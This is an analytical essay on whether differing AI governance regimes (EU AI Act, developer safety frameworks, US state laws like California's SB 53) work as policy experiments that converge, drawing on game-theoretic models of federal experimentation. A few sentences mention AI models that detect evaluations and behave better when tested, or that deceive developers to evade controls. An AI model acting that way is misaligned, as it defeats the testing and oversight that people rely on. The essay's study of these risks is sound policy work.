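# Policy Experimentation and Convergence in AI Governance

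## The claim that separate AI rules will converge and ease cooperation

The most capable general-purpose AI models, the kind behind chatbots and coding agents, carry risks that cross borders, such as help with biological weapons or automated cyberattacks. No single authority governs these models. The European Union, South Korea and several US states have passed laws, the US government tests models by agreement with their developers, China has issued frameworks and standards, and developers have written rules for themselves. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), a survey from November, describes governments, international organisations and businesses each developing practices within their own roles, while debate moves from general principles to specific rules, evaluations and commitments.

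Each government and company has built up a policy mix, the set of governance measures it uses. A mix can include binding laws, voluntary codes, a company's own safety rules, a public body that tests models, rules on liability (who pays when an AI system does harm) and duties to disclose information, though few mixes include all of these. On an optimistic view, governments and companies separately try different measures, learn from one another and end up with similar rules, which make it easier for them to cooperate.

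### Two policy mixes

The European Union's mix starts from a binding law, the AI Act, in force since 2024. The Act places duties on companies that offer general-purpose models on the EU market, and heavier ones on providers of the most advanced models. Those providers must notify the European Commission, the EU's executive, and assess and reduce systemic risks. A voluntary Code of Practice sets out a way to comply, and according to the Commission most of the relevant providers have signed it. The Commission's AI Office prefers to settle questions in technical talks with the companies. Since 2 August 2026 it has also been able to demand information, request access to a model for testing, fine a provider up to 3% of global annual turnover, or request the recall of a model. The EU has no special liability law for AI because it withdrew its proposed AI Liability Directive in early 2025.

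OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, follows a mix of rules centred on its own Preparedness Framework. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), an evidence review with advisers nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations, describes the framework's 2025 version. It covers biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and the ability of AI to improve itself. When a model reaches the level that OpenAI calls "High", the company must apply safeguards and security controls. At "Critical", it must halt further development until those protections meet a stricter standard. OpenAI has also signed the EU's Code of Practice and agreed to let a US government body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), evaluate its models before release. OpenAI chose the levels in its framework and can change them, but it cannot change the EU's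 AI Act, which also applies to it.

### Who is covered, and who can bind whom

OpenAI is a frontier developer, a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. Its Preparedness Framework is a safety framework, a document in which a developer explains how it assesses, limits and makes decisions about severe risks from its models. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published the first safety framework in September 2023. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) counts twelve companies, including Anthropic, that had published one by December 2025. Most of these frameworks rest on conditional promises that the company will take certain precautions if tests show that a model has a certain dangerous ability.

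Many lawmakers decide which models are advanced enough to regulate by using a compute threshold, an amount of training computation above which a rule applies. The threshold is measured in FLOP, single arithmetic operations such as one multiplication, and counts the total over a model's whole training, not the computer's speed. The AI Act's heavier duties begin above 10²⁵ FLOP, as PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow* (2025) sets out. The frontier AI laws of California and New York use 10²⁶, ten times as much. The difference changes who is covered. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a 2026 comparison from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), cites outside estimates for May 2026 that put three models above the higher threshold and around fifteen between the two. Training compute is also only a rough guide to danger. Developers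 can now make a model more capable by letting it compute for longer when it answers, and, as Bengio and colleagues point out, a threshold that counts only training may miss this.

The word "regulation" covers both legally binding rules and voluntary ones. In 2023 the British government published what it called a pro-innovation approach to AI regulation, which contained no legally binding requirements. The AI Act, which is enforced with fines, is also called regulation. *Comparing Apples to Oranges* (2025), a taxonomy of AI laws, warns that citizens who mistake voluntary guidelines for law will trust AI products more than they should. Some cases fall in between. Companies can choose whether to sign the Code of Practice, but the duties it helps them meet are legally binding. And California, New York and Illinois now require large developers to publish safety frameworks, which companies first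 wrote voluntarily.

A safety framework on its own binds only the company that wrote it. A US state can bind the developers within its jurisdiction, and Congress can override state law with a federal statute, which is called preemption, but it has not yet done so for AI. *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (2026), a commentary from George Washington University's Regulatory Studies Center, reports that state legislatures enacted almost 150 AI-related laws in 2025 and that in July of that year the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a preemption clause from a large spending and tax bill. In December, President Trump signed an executive order that threatened to withhold federal money from states whose AI laws conflict with national priorities. Colorado, Utah and Texas rolled back or narrowed legislation, while California, New York and Illinois went ahead with theirs.

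Congress may still replace separate state rules with federal ones. In September 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported on a draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws. The three big states seem to have expected federal rules. Their statutes let developers meet some state duties by following equivalent or stricter federal standards, as Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* explains.

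EU law applies in all member states and to any company that places a model on the EU market, wherever its offices are. A frontier developer in San Francisco can therefore be subject to California, US federal and EU rules at once. The federal government could override California's rules but not the EU's, and no world authority stands above both the US and the EU.

### Rivalry between companies and rivalry between governments

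Developers compete for customers and capability. Bengio and colleagues note that a company delaying a release for additional testing risks losing market share to a less cautious competitor. Whoever tries a stricter rule first therefore takes on that risk.

Governments compete for investment, which pushes them towards lighter rules. The journal article *AI regulation* models a game in which companies share the gains of moving to a lenient jurisdiction with that jurisdiction, giving some governments a reason to stay lenient. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) relays a warning that states may loosen their rules to gain an edge in AI development and so start a race to the bottom. But governments also compete for influence over rules, which can favour stricter ones. Many global companies chose to follow the EU's data protection law worldwide to avoid running separate systems for separate markets.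 The GW Regulatory Studies Center expects many frontier developers to treat the strictest of the American state laws the same way.

Rivalry between companies and rivalry between governments require different remedies. A national law can stop companies from undercutting each other within the country's market. No higher authority can pass such a law for governments that undercut each other, which is why the argument involves cooperation.

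### The argument in four premises

CSIS makes nearly the whole optimistic case for convergence in the United States. It describes the states as "laboratories of democracy" that have tried several kinds of AI bill. The most burdensome bills failed and more modest ones became law, and CSIS thinks Congress could use those laws as a blueprint. It also sees the similarity between American and European rules as a possible path to international harmonisation, in which one common rule replaces different ones. An opinion piece from the Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP), *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026), extends the idea to governments that distrust each other. It argues that similar policies are emerging independently in Washington, Beijing, Brussels, Seoul and Abu Dhabi, and could work together without a world government.

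Taken apart, the argument has four premises:

1. The differing policy mixes are experiments.
2. Other governments and developers learn from them.
3. The mixes therefore grow alike.
4. Likeness makes cooperation easier.

Two different rules amount to an experiment only if somebody observes their effects and can change course afterwards. Premise 1 would be doubtful if nobody collected results or could tell which rule produced them. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues judged it too early to assess in detail how the new laws affect risk, and they found only limited evidence on whether companies' own practices work. Some of the state experiments that CSIS describes also ended before any rule took effect. In September 2024, California's governor vetoed S.B. 1047, a strict bill that would have required developers to be able to shut down their models. Legislators could learn from the bill what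 was politically possible, but not whether a shutdown requirement prevents accidents.

Premise 2 is about learning, which is harder to show than copying. Governments that adopt a provision before anyone has seen its results are only copying the text. The Great American AI Act, a draft federal law released by two members of the House of Representatives in June 2026, comes close to an example. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* found that the draft's rules for frontier models closely track the laws of California, New York and Illinois, but the governor of Illinois had not yet signed that state's law, so the drafters could not have learned from its results. It would also count against the premise if similar rules came from a common source. CSIS itself leans towards that explanation, because many of the same companies, academics and civil society groups took part in the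 drafting on both sides of the Atlantic over the same two years.

Premise 3 is about change, so the similarity of two laws at one point in time cannot establish it, since they may have been more similar the year before. The premise would also be false if governments came to share labels and institutions but continued to impose different requirements on developers. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026), a study of countries such as Canada, Chile and the United Arab Emirates, comes close to finding this. The twenty jurisdictions are similar in the institutions they use and in what they have declined to govern, but they differ in the binding duties they place on the companies that build the models. Ten of them impose no reporting duty of their own.

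The "therefore" in premise 3 needs to be checked separately, because governments that undercut each other to attract investment will also end up with similar rules, all of them weak. The mixes would then have grown alike, but for a different reason than the argument gives.

There is a plain case for premise 4. Incompatible national standards can split markets and make safety measures less effective, as Bengio and colleagues note, and an authority can make better use of a foreign test result if both countries test for the same thing. Governments that have matching rules but still will not share information or accept limits on their own companies would count against the premise. Chatham House, the London institute for international affairs, gives reasons to expect such cases. It considers cooperation on AI near impossible at present, and blames rapid geopolitical change, weak institutions and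 the imbalance between governments and companies. In its view, the United States, home to many of the largest AI companies, has no incentive to constrain them, and durable governance may come only in response to a crisis. If that is right, differences between national rules are not what prevents cooperation, and convergence would not bring it about.

The GCSP piece answers that the great powers fear the same few catastrophes. It cites a May 2026 statement by US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent that Washington and Beijing would establish a protocol to keep the most advanced models away from terrorists. If the protocol materialises, it would count against Chatham House's position. It is weaker support for premise 4, because the piece also concedes that different countries' legal instruments are often incompatible, and governments that cooperate out of a shared fear may not need similar rules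 first.

The premises can also fail separately. If the same circle of experts drafted most of the rules, premise 2 would be false, but premise 4 could still be true, because a common reporting form is equally convenient whoever designed it. However, there would no longer be any assurance that the common rules are good.

### Coordination against experimentation

Agreeing on common rules removes the differences that policy experiments need. Bengio and colleagues write that without strong international coordination, countries find it harder to deal with cross-border harms, firms that relocate to escape strict rules, governments that lack the capacity to regulate, and incompatible standards. But they also write that coordination constrains national sovereignty, reduces regulatory experimentation, can take long negotiations between countries with different values, and can leave each country less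 room to fit its rules to its own institutions.

They attribute these costs to coordination in general, regardless of when it happens. But the loss of experimentation probably matters most at an early stage, when nobody knows which rules work and a common rule would commit everyone to a guess. Bengio and colleagues make a related point about policy of any kind: acting too early can entrench ineffective measures, while waiting for conclusive evidence can leave society exposed. They call this the "evidence dilemma", but they do not say which danger is greater, or where and in what form countries should coordinate.

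The answer may differ by issue. *What Should be Internationalised in AI Governance?* starts from the view that international cooperation is costly and that some AI issues do not require it, then applies the same four reasons for coordination to nine policy areas. It finds strong benefits in international rules for compute providers, the companies that supply computing power. On this approach, governments could agree early on rules where one country's lapse would harm others, and keep trying different rules where a bad one would mostly affect the country that adopted it.

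## What makes a policy an experiment

The idea of American states as laboratories, which CSIS applies to AI bills, comes from a lawsuit over an Oklahoma licensing law. In 1925 the state began to require a licence for the ice business and let a commission refuse one where a town did not need another plant. The U.S. Supreme Court struck the law down in *New State Ice Co. v. Liebmann* in 1932, and Justice Louis Brandeis dissented. He was writing during the Great Depression, when some businessmen wanted similar licences for any industry with too many factories. Brandeis admitted that nobody knew whether this would work and that it might do more harm than the problem it was meant to solve, but he thought courts should let governments find out. He wrote that one brave state could, if its citizens agreed, "serve as a laboratory" and test new policies without risk to the rest of the country.

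Oklahoma's ice-licensing law was not much of an experiment. The state had already regulated ice companies for 17 years, and its commission had been asking for clearer powers since 1911. Brandeis cited this history to show that the law was reasonable, but it also suggests that Oklahoma did much of its learning before passing the law. He also did not explain, in the laboratory passage, who would measure how the licences affected prices or supply.

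Justice Brandeis's claim that a state can experiment without risk to the rest of the country fits the ice business, which his case concerned, better than it fits AI. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which California's governor requested, points out that a government can regulate pesticides or buildings within its own borders, while computing technologies cross them. If California tries a weak rule on the developers based there and it fails, the failure may harm people elsewhere.

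### Three conditions

A policy is an experiment if the people who adopt it are uncertain whether it works, somebody observes what happens, and the result can change a later decision by the same government or another. A controlled trial also requires researchers to assign the policy to some places at random and compare them with the rest, and countries will not adopt frontier AI laws that way.

Even under the weaker test, two states with different rules are not running an experiment if nobody compares the effects. Symbolic legislation also fails the test. A legislature that passes a law mainly to show voters its concern achieves that goal when the law is signed, so later findings about safety would not change its mind.

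The law professors Wiseman and Owen, in *Federal Laboratories of Democracy* (2018), list six features of a policy experiment: a hypothesis, a difference in policy that tests it, some control over other possible explanations, data collection and analysis, a written record, and repetition with adjustments. They do not expect any policy to do well on all six, and they rank experiments on a continuum of rigour. Randomised trials are at the top. In the middle are policies that governments vary on purpose while collecting good data on the results. Wiseman and Owen also accept what they call "tin-standard" experiments, which have an unclear hypothesis and uneven data, because these are sometimes the best anyone can do. They put states that try different solutions to a problem without coordination near the bottom. The three conditions do not include control over other explanations, so researchers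 can still draw the wrong conclusions from a policy that meets them.

Their most rigorous example is American soil policy. From the late 1920s the US Department of Agriculture set up stations around the country to find out which crops and ploughing methods kept topsoil from washing or blowing away. Federal scientists tested rival theories in controlled experiments, published the results and changed the programme accordingly. The federal government ran the programme, with some help from the states.

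Researchers can usually learn much less from ordinary differences between states. Wiseman and Owen explain that states differ in population, geography and economy as well as in law, and that their laws often differ in several ways at once. They compare this to a medical laboratory with fifty research animals, no two the same. A state may also switch to a neighbour's promising approach before anyone has enough data to judge either one. Officials who sponsored a policy already believe in it, so they have little reason to pay for a study that might prove them wrong.

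The GW Regulatory Studies Center expects many frontier AI developers to follow the strictest state's rules everywhere. If a developer does, people in a state with no AI law get the same models, with the same precautions, as people in California, so comparing the two states cannot show whether California's law works. Researchers could instead compare developers just above and just below a compute threshold, but too few models exceed the higher American threshold to do this.

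### Why rules differ when nobody means to experiment

Governments have many reasons besides experimentation to write their own rules. One is that they worry about different things. Utah requires some chatbots to identify themselves as artificial, Colorado legislated on automated decisions about people, and California's law on frontier models addresses catastrophes. Another is that their publics have different values. In a 2023 survey that Bommasani and colleagues cite, 48% of Californians were worried or pessimistic about generative AI and 38% were optimistic or excited. A more enthusiastic public might reasonably accept more risk for faster progress. No experiment could settle that disagreement, because the two publics could agree on everything a rule does and still want different rules.

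A government's legal powers also shape the text of its laws. American courts are more likely to uphold a duty to disclose if the information is factual and uncontroversial, since the Constitution limits the government's power to compel speech. Legislators in Sacramento have to draft around that limit, which does not bind those in Brussels. Whether a government hosts frontier developers also matters. California can regulate companies with offices and staff in the state, whereas a country that hosts none mostly controls access to its own market and may fear that the companies will stay away.

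State leaders also have political motives. Sometimes they follow their national party's line, and sometimes they want to build a reputation by doing something new. Some also want other governments to copy their laws. Bommasani and colleagues tell California that it can offer a "blueprint for well-balanced policies beyond its borders". That ambition may encourage a state to go first, but it also gives the state an interest in saying that its law works.

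A policy can count as an experiment whatever the motive for adopting it. Researchers can study a policy difference that arose by accident or for political reasons, as economists often do with natural experiments. But someone has to do the study, since the legislature did not plan one.

### Who runs the laboratory

Tyler and Gerken (2021), in *The Myth of the Laboratories of Democracy*, argue that the real laboratories are networks of interest groups, activists and funders, which would make state officials more like test subjects than scientists. State governments have little money and weak incentives to try anything new, partly because they can wait and copy others. Yet they keep producing new policies because, Tyler and Gerken argue, outside organisations do most of the work of developing and promoting them. After Republicans won full control of Iowa's government in 2016, for instance, the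 state changed its rules for public sector unions. The bill drew heavily on a proposal from the American Legislative Exchange Council, a conservative-leaning group. Think tanks in an allied network published briefs in its favour, and another organisation pressed legislators to pledge their support.

The objection is convincing about where new policies come from, but it does not refute the first premise, because none of the three conditions concerns who wrote the policy. A lobby group's bill can still be an experiment if people are uncertain about its effects, observe them and respond.

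If one network supplies the text for three states, those states have tried one idea three times, so fifty states may not be trying fifty ideas. Wiseman and Owen note that a policy which spreads to a similar neighbouring state gets a kind of retest. But three copies provide no evidence about the alternatives that no network promoted. This matters for AI because the groups that drafted AI laws overlap.

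Wiseman and Owen observe that officials tend to hear about other states' policies through intermediaries, who may have strong motives to slant what they pass on. An organisation that campaigned for a law in one state and is now campaigning for it in another is unlikely to publicise the law's failures. The premise that states learn from each other's policies therefore holds best where someone other than a law's sponsors collects and publishes the results.

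### A sandbox and a disclosure law

A regulatory sandbox is a scheme in which a regulator lets selected companies try out a product for a limited time under supervision, often with some rules relaxed. For example, a health regulator might let four hospitals use an AI system to draft instructions for patients going home, with a doctor checking every draft at two hospitals and one in ten at the other two. Afterwards the regulator publishes the error rates. This is an experiment because the regulator did not know beforehand whether checking one in ten was enough, errors are common enough to count within months, and the regulator can use the results to decide which rule to write for all hospitals.

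This sandbox meets all three conditions. It falls short of a controlled trial, since hospitals that volunteer are probably more careful than average and know that the regulator is watching. Varying the rule between hospitals also matters, because if all four had worked under the same rule, the regulator would have learned about the product but very little about the rule.

A law that only requires developers to publish their safety frameworks tests whether a legal duty makes companies disclose, because officials can count how many publish and how promptly. But if nobody measures whether the companies' models become safer, the law is not an experiment in safety, and a second legislature that copies it for its safety benefits does so without evidence that those benefits exist.

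In September 2024, the month he vetoed S.B. 1047, California Governor Gavin Newsom asked three experts for the study that became the California report. Bommasani and colleagues start from how little outsiders know. In a 2024 index, major developers averaged 31% for openness about how they reduce risks and 15% for openness about what their models do once people use them. The report therefore recommends "evidence-generating policy", rules designed partly to produce the information that later rules will need.

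Bommasani and colleagues do not think disclosure is enough. They acknowledge the criticism that it can become "transparency washing", in which companies publish more and nothing else changes. They also recall that tobacco companies told the public the science on smoking was uncertain while holding their own research on its harms. So they want outside evaluators to check what developers claim, and legal protection for those evaluators and for whistleblowers. They also propose a system for reporting harmful incidents after a model's release, like those for aircraft and vaccines. Reporting would be mandatory for developers and voluntary for users. The government would begin with a narrow list of reportable harms and revise it as reports came in, so that results could change the rule.

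A year after the veto, California enacted SB 53, its law on frontier models. Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models* says the law is in line with the governor's AI policy blueprint, which favoured evidence-building and standard disclosures over prescriptive controls. Developers must publish frameworks and reports on new models. They must also report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within fifteen days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent threat to the public, according to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law*. Large developers send the office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally every three months, according to Center for AI Safety's *California's SB-53 Passes the Legislature*.

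The definition of an incident limits what the state can learn. According to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) or the loss of control over a model counts if it results in death or bodily injury. A theft that had not yet hurt anyone would fall outside that wording. One category does cover conduct before any injury, when a model uses deception to get around its developer's controls in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

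Confidentiality is the other limit. SB 53, as codified on the legal research site Counsel Stack, exempts incident reports and internal risk assessments from California's public records law, though officials can pass reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or state agencies. The exemption has good reasons behind it, since a report might describe a security hole. But it leaves California's lawmakers much better placed to learn from the law than lawmakers in New York or Brussels, who depend on what California chooses or is obliged to share. Even if SB 53 becomes an experiment for California, other governments could end up mostly copying its text without learning much from its results.

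### Measuring a catastrophe that has not happened

Seat belts were comparatively easy to evaluate because car crashes are frequent. Bommasani and colleagues cite an official estimate that belts have saved more than 8,900 American lives a year over four decades. Nobody can count lives saved from an AI catastrophe in this way.

Suppose a law cuts the chance of a catastrophe from 1% a year to 0.5%. The chance of avoiding catastrophe for ten years is then about 90% without the law (0.99¹⁰) and 95% with it (0.995¹⁰). These probabilities are so close that a decade without a catastrophe is hardly any evidence that the law works. Even a century without one would be weak evidence, since the chance of that is 37% without the law and 61% with it. And a catastrophe in year three would not prove the law useless.

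Governments therefore have to measure something more frequent that they believe is connected to the catastrophe. They could count near misses, as aviation authorities do. They could pay outside teams to attack a developer's safeguards and record how often the attacks succeed, or check whether independent tests confirm what a company wrote in its framework. They could also time how long a developer takes to notice a staged theft of its model weights.

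Each of these measures can mislead. Companies under-report incidents even where reporting is mandatory, so a rise in reports may reflect greater danger or more honest reporting. Test results have also become harder to trust. Bommasani and colleagues describe new evidence that models can often detect an evaluation, and a model that does so might behave better than it would in ordinary use. The link between the measure and the catastrophe is itself a theory. Bommasani and colleagues defend some reliance on theory, pointing out that nobody needs to watch a nuclear weapon explode to predict the damage. That is fair, but physicists understand bombs far better than anyone understands how a frontier model might escape control. A law that reduces successful attacks on safeguards has probably made misuse harder, but it may have done nothing about a model that deceives its developer.

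Wiseman and Owen warn that researchers can compare jurisdictions only if the data come from uniform measures and consistent methods. If California counts a theft of model weights only when someone gets hurt, and another government counts every theft, their totals cannot show whose rule works better. Governments that want to learn from each other's rules would first have to agree on what to count.

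## Incentives to experiment, copy or wait

Even if governments agreed on what to count, one of them would still have to try a rule first. That government pays to draft and enforce the rule, may drive companies away, and takes the blame if the rule fails. Other governments can wait and copy whatever works, which economists call free-riding. But if every government waits, there are no AI rules for any of them to learn from.

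*Risk Taking and Reelection* (Rose-Ackerman, 1980) pioneered the formal study of the problem. In her account, politicians want to keep their jobs, and they have less reason to try something risky themselves when they can copy a neighbour. Governments that do not coordinate may also waste effort by running the same trial twice. Later economists modelled governments as strategic, with each one considering what the others will do when it chooses.

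Copying between governments is common. Strumpf (2002), in *Does Government Decentralization Increase Policy Innovation?*, notes that ten American states copied California's Fair Trade Law of 1931 word for word, including two serious typographical errors, which suggests that they did not closely study the text or its effects. But Strumpf also cites a survey in which state legislators said they evaluate other states' policies before proposing their own.

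### Two districts and three decisions

Callander and Harstad (2013), in *Experimentation in Federal Systems*, a paper that appeared in its final form in 2015, study a choice that earlier models left out. Their governments decide what kind of policy to try as well as whether to try one. There are two districts, A and B, which could be states or countries, and they make three decisions in order:

1. Each district chooses a location for its policy, which is a point on a line. For AI, the line might run from light rules to strict ones. Each district has an ideal point on the line, and the two ideal points lie a distance h apart.
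2. Each district decides whether to pay a cost k to experiment with its policy. The experiment succeeds with probability p, and success raises the value of the policy by 1.
3. Both districts see both results. Each then keeps its own policy or adopts the other's. Neither can switch to a third policy, because developing one from scratch would cost too much.

The payoff to district i, which can be A or B, is

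uᵢ = Iᵢ − c(yᵢ − tᵢ) − Jᵢk

Here Iᵢ is 1 if the district's final policy has proved successful and 0 otherwise. That policy is located at yᵢ and the district's ideal point is tᵢ, and c(yᵢ − tᵢ) is the district's loss from the distance between them. Jᵢ is 1 if the district ran its own experiment and 0 otherwise, and k is the cost of that experiment. In the quadratic version of the model, the loss at distance d is qd²/2, where q is the weight that districts put on distance, so doubling the distance quadruples the loss.

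Suppose that p = 0.5, k = 0.3, q = 1 and h = 0.5, with A's ideal point at −0.25 and B's at 0.25. A district with no neighbour would experiment, because its average gain of 0.5 exceeds k by 0.2.

If the two districts could commit to maximising their total payoff, both would experiment, and each would move its policy towards the other's by p(1 − p)h = 0.125. The term p(1 − p), here 0.25, is the chance that a particular district succeeds while the other fails, which is when copying is useful. Each district loses slightly by moving away from its own ideal, but a neighbour that fails and copies it gains more than that. The policies would end up 0.25 apart, and each district would get a payoff of about 0.427.

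### Why the districts move apart

Without a binding agreement, each district would rather wait for its neighbour to experiment. Suppose both districts' policies are at their ideal points. If both experiment, there is a 75% chance that at least one succeeds, which gives each district an expected benefit of 0.75. In a quarter of cases, a district has to copy a policy 0.5 away, which lowers its payoff by 0.125 each time, or 0.031 on average. Subtracting 0.3 for its own experiment leaves 0.419. If it lets its neighbour experiment alone, its chance of a working policy falls to 50%, but it avoids the 0.3 and gets 0.5 × (1 − 0.125) = 0.438. The neighbour then gets only 0.2.

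A district can stop its neighbour from waiting by making its own policy less attractive to copy. In equilibrium, where neither district gains by changing its choice alone, each moves its policy 0.15 outward, past its own ideal point. A district that copied would be 0.65 from its ideal, which would lower its payoff by 0.211. Waiting and experimenting then have the same payoff, 0.389, which is just enough to keep both districts experimenting.

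| Arrangement | A's policy | B's policy | Distance apart | Average payoff to each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best joint outcome | −0.125 | 0.125 | 0.25 | 0.427 |
| Both experiment at their ideal points (unstable) | −0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.419 |
| Equilibrium without a central authority | −0.40 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.389 |
| Equilibrium with a common rule imposed after the trials | −0.40 | 0.40 | 0.80 before the common rule | 0.339 |

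Both districts would gain if they agreed to experiment at their ideal points. But each would then be tempted to skip its own experiment, and nobody can enforce the agreement.

Districts can do worse when their preferences are too similar. If the two had identical preferences, only one would experiment, and their payoffs would average 0.35. If their ideal points were about 0.63 apart, each would get 0.40, because the other's policy would already be unattractive enough to discourage copying and neither would need to move its own. The governments with the most to learn from each other are therefore also the most tempted to wait.

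Copying still brings the policies closer together in the end. Half the time, exactly one of the two experiments succeeds, and both districts then use the same policy. Otherwise they stay 0.80 apart, so the average gap falls from 0.80 to 0.40. This fall is convergence through learning, but much of the original gap existed only because each district was guarding against a free-rider.

### A common rule after the trials

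Callander and Harstad propose that a central authority should let two districts experiment freely and then impose one district's policy on both. If only one experiment succeeds, the authority picks that policy. If both succeed or both fail, it picks the one closer to the median voter's preference, which nobody knows exactly in advance. The districts therefore compete to have their own policy chosen, since the loser must adopt the winner's.

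The contest strengthens the incentive to experiment when p is below one half and weakens it when p is above. If the neighbour fails, a district that succeeds gets a working policy and avoids the risk of having to adopt the neighbour's failed one. If the neighbour succeeds too, the authority discards one of the two policies, so the district's own success is wasted half the time. This loss outweighs the earlier gain only when p is above one half.

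At p = 0.5 they cancel out. In the worked case, the districts still move 0.15 outward, and the common rule only lowers each district's payoff, from 0.389 to 0.339, because the district now has to use its neighbour's policy half the time.

A common rule works better when experiments are more likely to fail. With p = 1/3, k = 0.25, q = 2 and ideal points 0.3 apart, each district moves 0.27 outward without a common rule and gets a payoff of 0.179, while under a common rule each moves only 0.13 outward and gets 0.206. But if the ideal points are more than about 0.35 apart, the common rule suits the losing district so badly that both districts would do better, on average, without it. The case for a common rule also weakens with more districts. In an extension with n districts, the rule cannot help if n is at least 1/p, so with ten districts it could help only if each experiment had less than a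 one in ten chance of success.

These figures leave out any benefit from having the same rule, such as lower compliance costs for companies that operate in both places. Suppose each district gains an extra G whenever their final policies match. In the first example, they always gain G if they harmonise, but only half the time if they copy. Harmonising is then better if G exceeds 0.1, a tenth of the value of a successful policy. The best reason to harmonise AI rules may therefore be the savings from common rules, even if the contest does little to encourage experiments.

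Callander's real-world example is American health insurance. Andrews (2015), writing for Stanford's business school, reports Callander's view that the Affordable Care Act adopted elements of the most successful state scheme, in Massachusetts. The states had never agreed to adopt the winner's policy, but Callander argues that the American system does this implicitly, since successful state policies tend to become national. The example shows a state policy becoming national policy, but it is weaker evidence that the contest motivates states, because it can do so only if they expect it beforehand. A federal AI law that cancelled state rules without adopting the best of them would not give states this incentive.

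### When free-riding produces variety

Strumpf also finds that local governments tend to experiment too little, but he identifies a case in which free-riding helps. In his model, governments choose between a safe policy with a known payoff and an experimental one whose payoff is uncertain but correlated between regions. A central government, which has to use the same policy everywhere, experiments more than local governments if the regions are similar enough, and the difference grows with the number of regions.

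The comparison can change if there are two equally promising experiments. A region learns little by repeating its neighbour's trial, because it can already observe the results, so it learns more from trying the other policy. Two selfish regions may therefore divide the experiments between them, while the central government can only try one at a time. This result unexpectedly supports the idea of states as laboratories.

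Cai and Treisman (2007), in *Political decentralization and policy experimentation*, find that local governments may instead all choose the same experiment. The results differ because Strumpf assumes that two experiments look equally good in advance, whereas Cai and Treisman assume that one has clearly better odds than the rest. Each region then prefers this favourite even if its neighbours are already trying it. In AI policy, US legislators seem to have a similar favourite, the duty to publish safety frameworks. Stricter ideas such as a shutdown requirement may therefore go untested, even if they have a reasonable chance of working.

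### Elections

Cai and Treisman reject the assumption that a central government must treat every region alike. They cite a 2003 survey that counted well over 100 pilot schemes by the British government in the previous five years, on subjects from smoking to drug sentencing. If a central government can also run local trials, whether it does depends on its politicians' willingness to experiment.

Their model has three districts and two rounds, preceded by an election in which candidates promise policies. Suppose a successful policy gains a district 1 per round, a failed one loses it 2, and a policy that succeeds works equally well in every district. If an experiment has a 45% chance of success, the district that tries it loses 0.65 on average in the first round (0.45 × 1 − 0.55 × 2) and gains only 0.45 in the second, so no local government will try it. The three districts together gain 1.35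 in the second round, which makes a trial worthwhile, and the best number of trials is two. A central government also runs two on average, because its politicians need votes from more than one district and so care about what the others learn.

If the chance of success falls to 30%, a trial loses 1.1 in the first round and brings the whole country only 0.9 in the second, so no government should run one. Local governments run none, but the central government runs one on average, because a candidate for national office needs to win only two of the three districts and can please those two by using the third as a test site. Cai and Treisman conclude that decentralised governments usually experiment too little and centralised ones too much.

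Politicians' willingness to experiment also depends on how voters judge them. Strumpf shows that competition between local politicians encourages experiments if voters reward whoever runs the most successful one. If voters reward the best current results instead, the safe policy becomes more attractive. Willems (2013), in *Political Accountability and Policy Experimentation*, likewise finds that re-election concerns push politicians towards the status quo when voters are trying to judge their competence. This is discouraging for AI laws aimed at rare catastrophes, because the costs of these laws are visible long before their benefits.

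Cai and Treisman also offer a rough historical check. Among the 30 countries then in the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, the United States was 23rd to pass national laws on old-age pensions, disability benefits and support for survivors. Counting the first state laws instead would raise it only to about 18th. Many things besides federalism could explain the delay, but the ranking is not evidence that a country innovates faster when it has many states that can experiment.

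### How well the assumptions fit AI rules

The assumption about drafting costs fits AI rules well. Most legislatures lack the expertise to design a frontier AI law from scratch, so they tend to adapt existing ones, as the drafters of the Great American AI Act did with state laws.

The assumption that everyone sees the results fits AI governance less well. Anyone can read another government's law, but California keeps the incident reports it receives under SB 53 out of its public records. In Callander and Harstad's model, a little opacity is useful. If a copier in the first example got only 92.5% of the value of its neighbour's success, waiting would be less tempting, both districts would experiment at their ideal points, and each would get 0.40 instead of 0.389. But if copiers got nothing, each district would get only 0.2. The model therefore gives governments some reason to withhold details,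 but a much stronger reason to share most of what they learn.

The model's assumption that policies clearly succeed or fail is the one that fits AI worst. Because catastrophes are so rare, a government that waits may have a rule to copy but no evidence that it works. A central authority would have the same difficulty choosing a winner, and might pick the most popular rule or the one companies disliked least. The model also treats a policy's location as a matter of taste that has no effect on its chance of success, but for AI, one aspect of location, how strict a rule is, may well decide whether it works.

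AI governance also involves many more than two players, including companies, and the larger number makes waiting more tempting. If developers follow the strictest state's law everywhere, other states can free-ride without copying anything, and California could not prevent that by making its law less attractive to their legislatures. The ten middle-power jurisdictions without a reporting duty of their own may be waiting for others to act, but they may also doubt that they have enough power over foreign developers to impose one.

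Governments can run too many experiments when the harm falls outside their borders. Cai and Treisman consider local experiments that damage neighbouring districts, such as relaxing pollution controls to attract investment. In their model, the amount of damage does not affect how many of these experiments local governments run. The same may be true of governments that loosen their AI rules to attract developers, which could lead to too many trials of lax rules and too few of strict ones.

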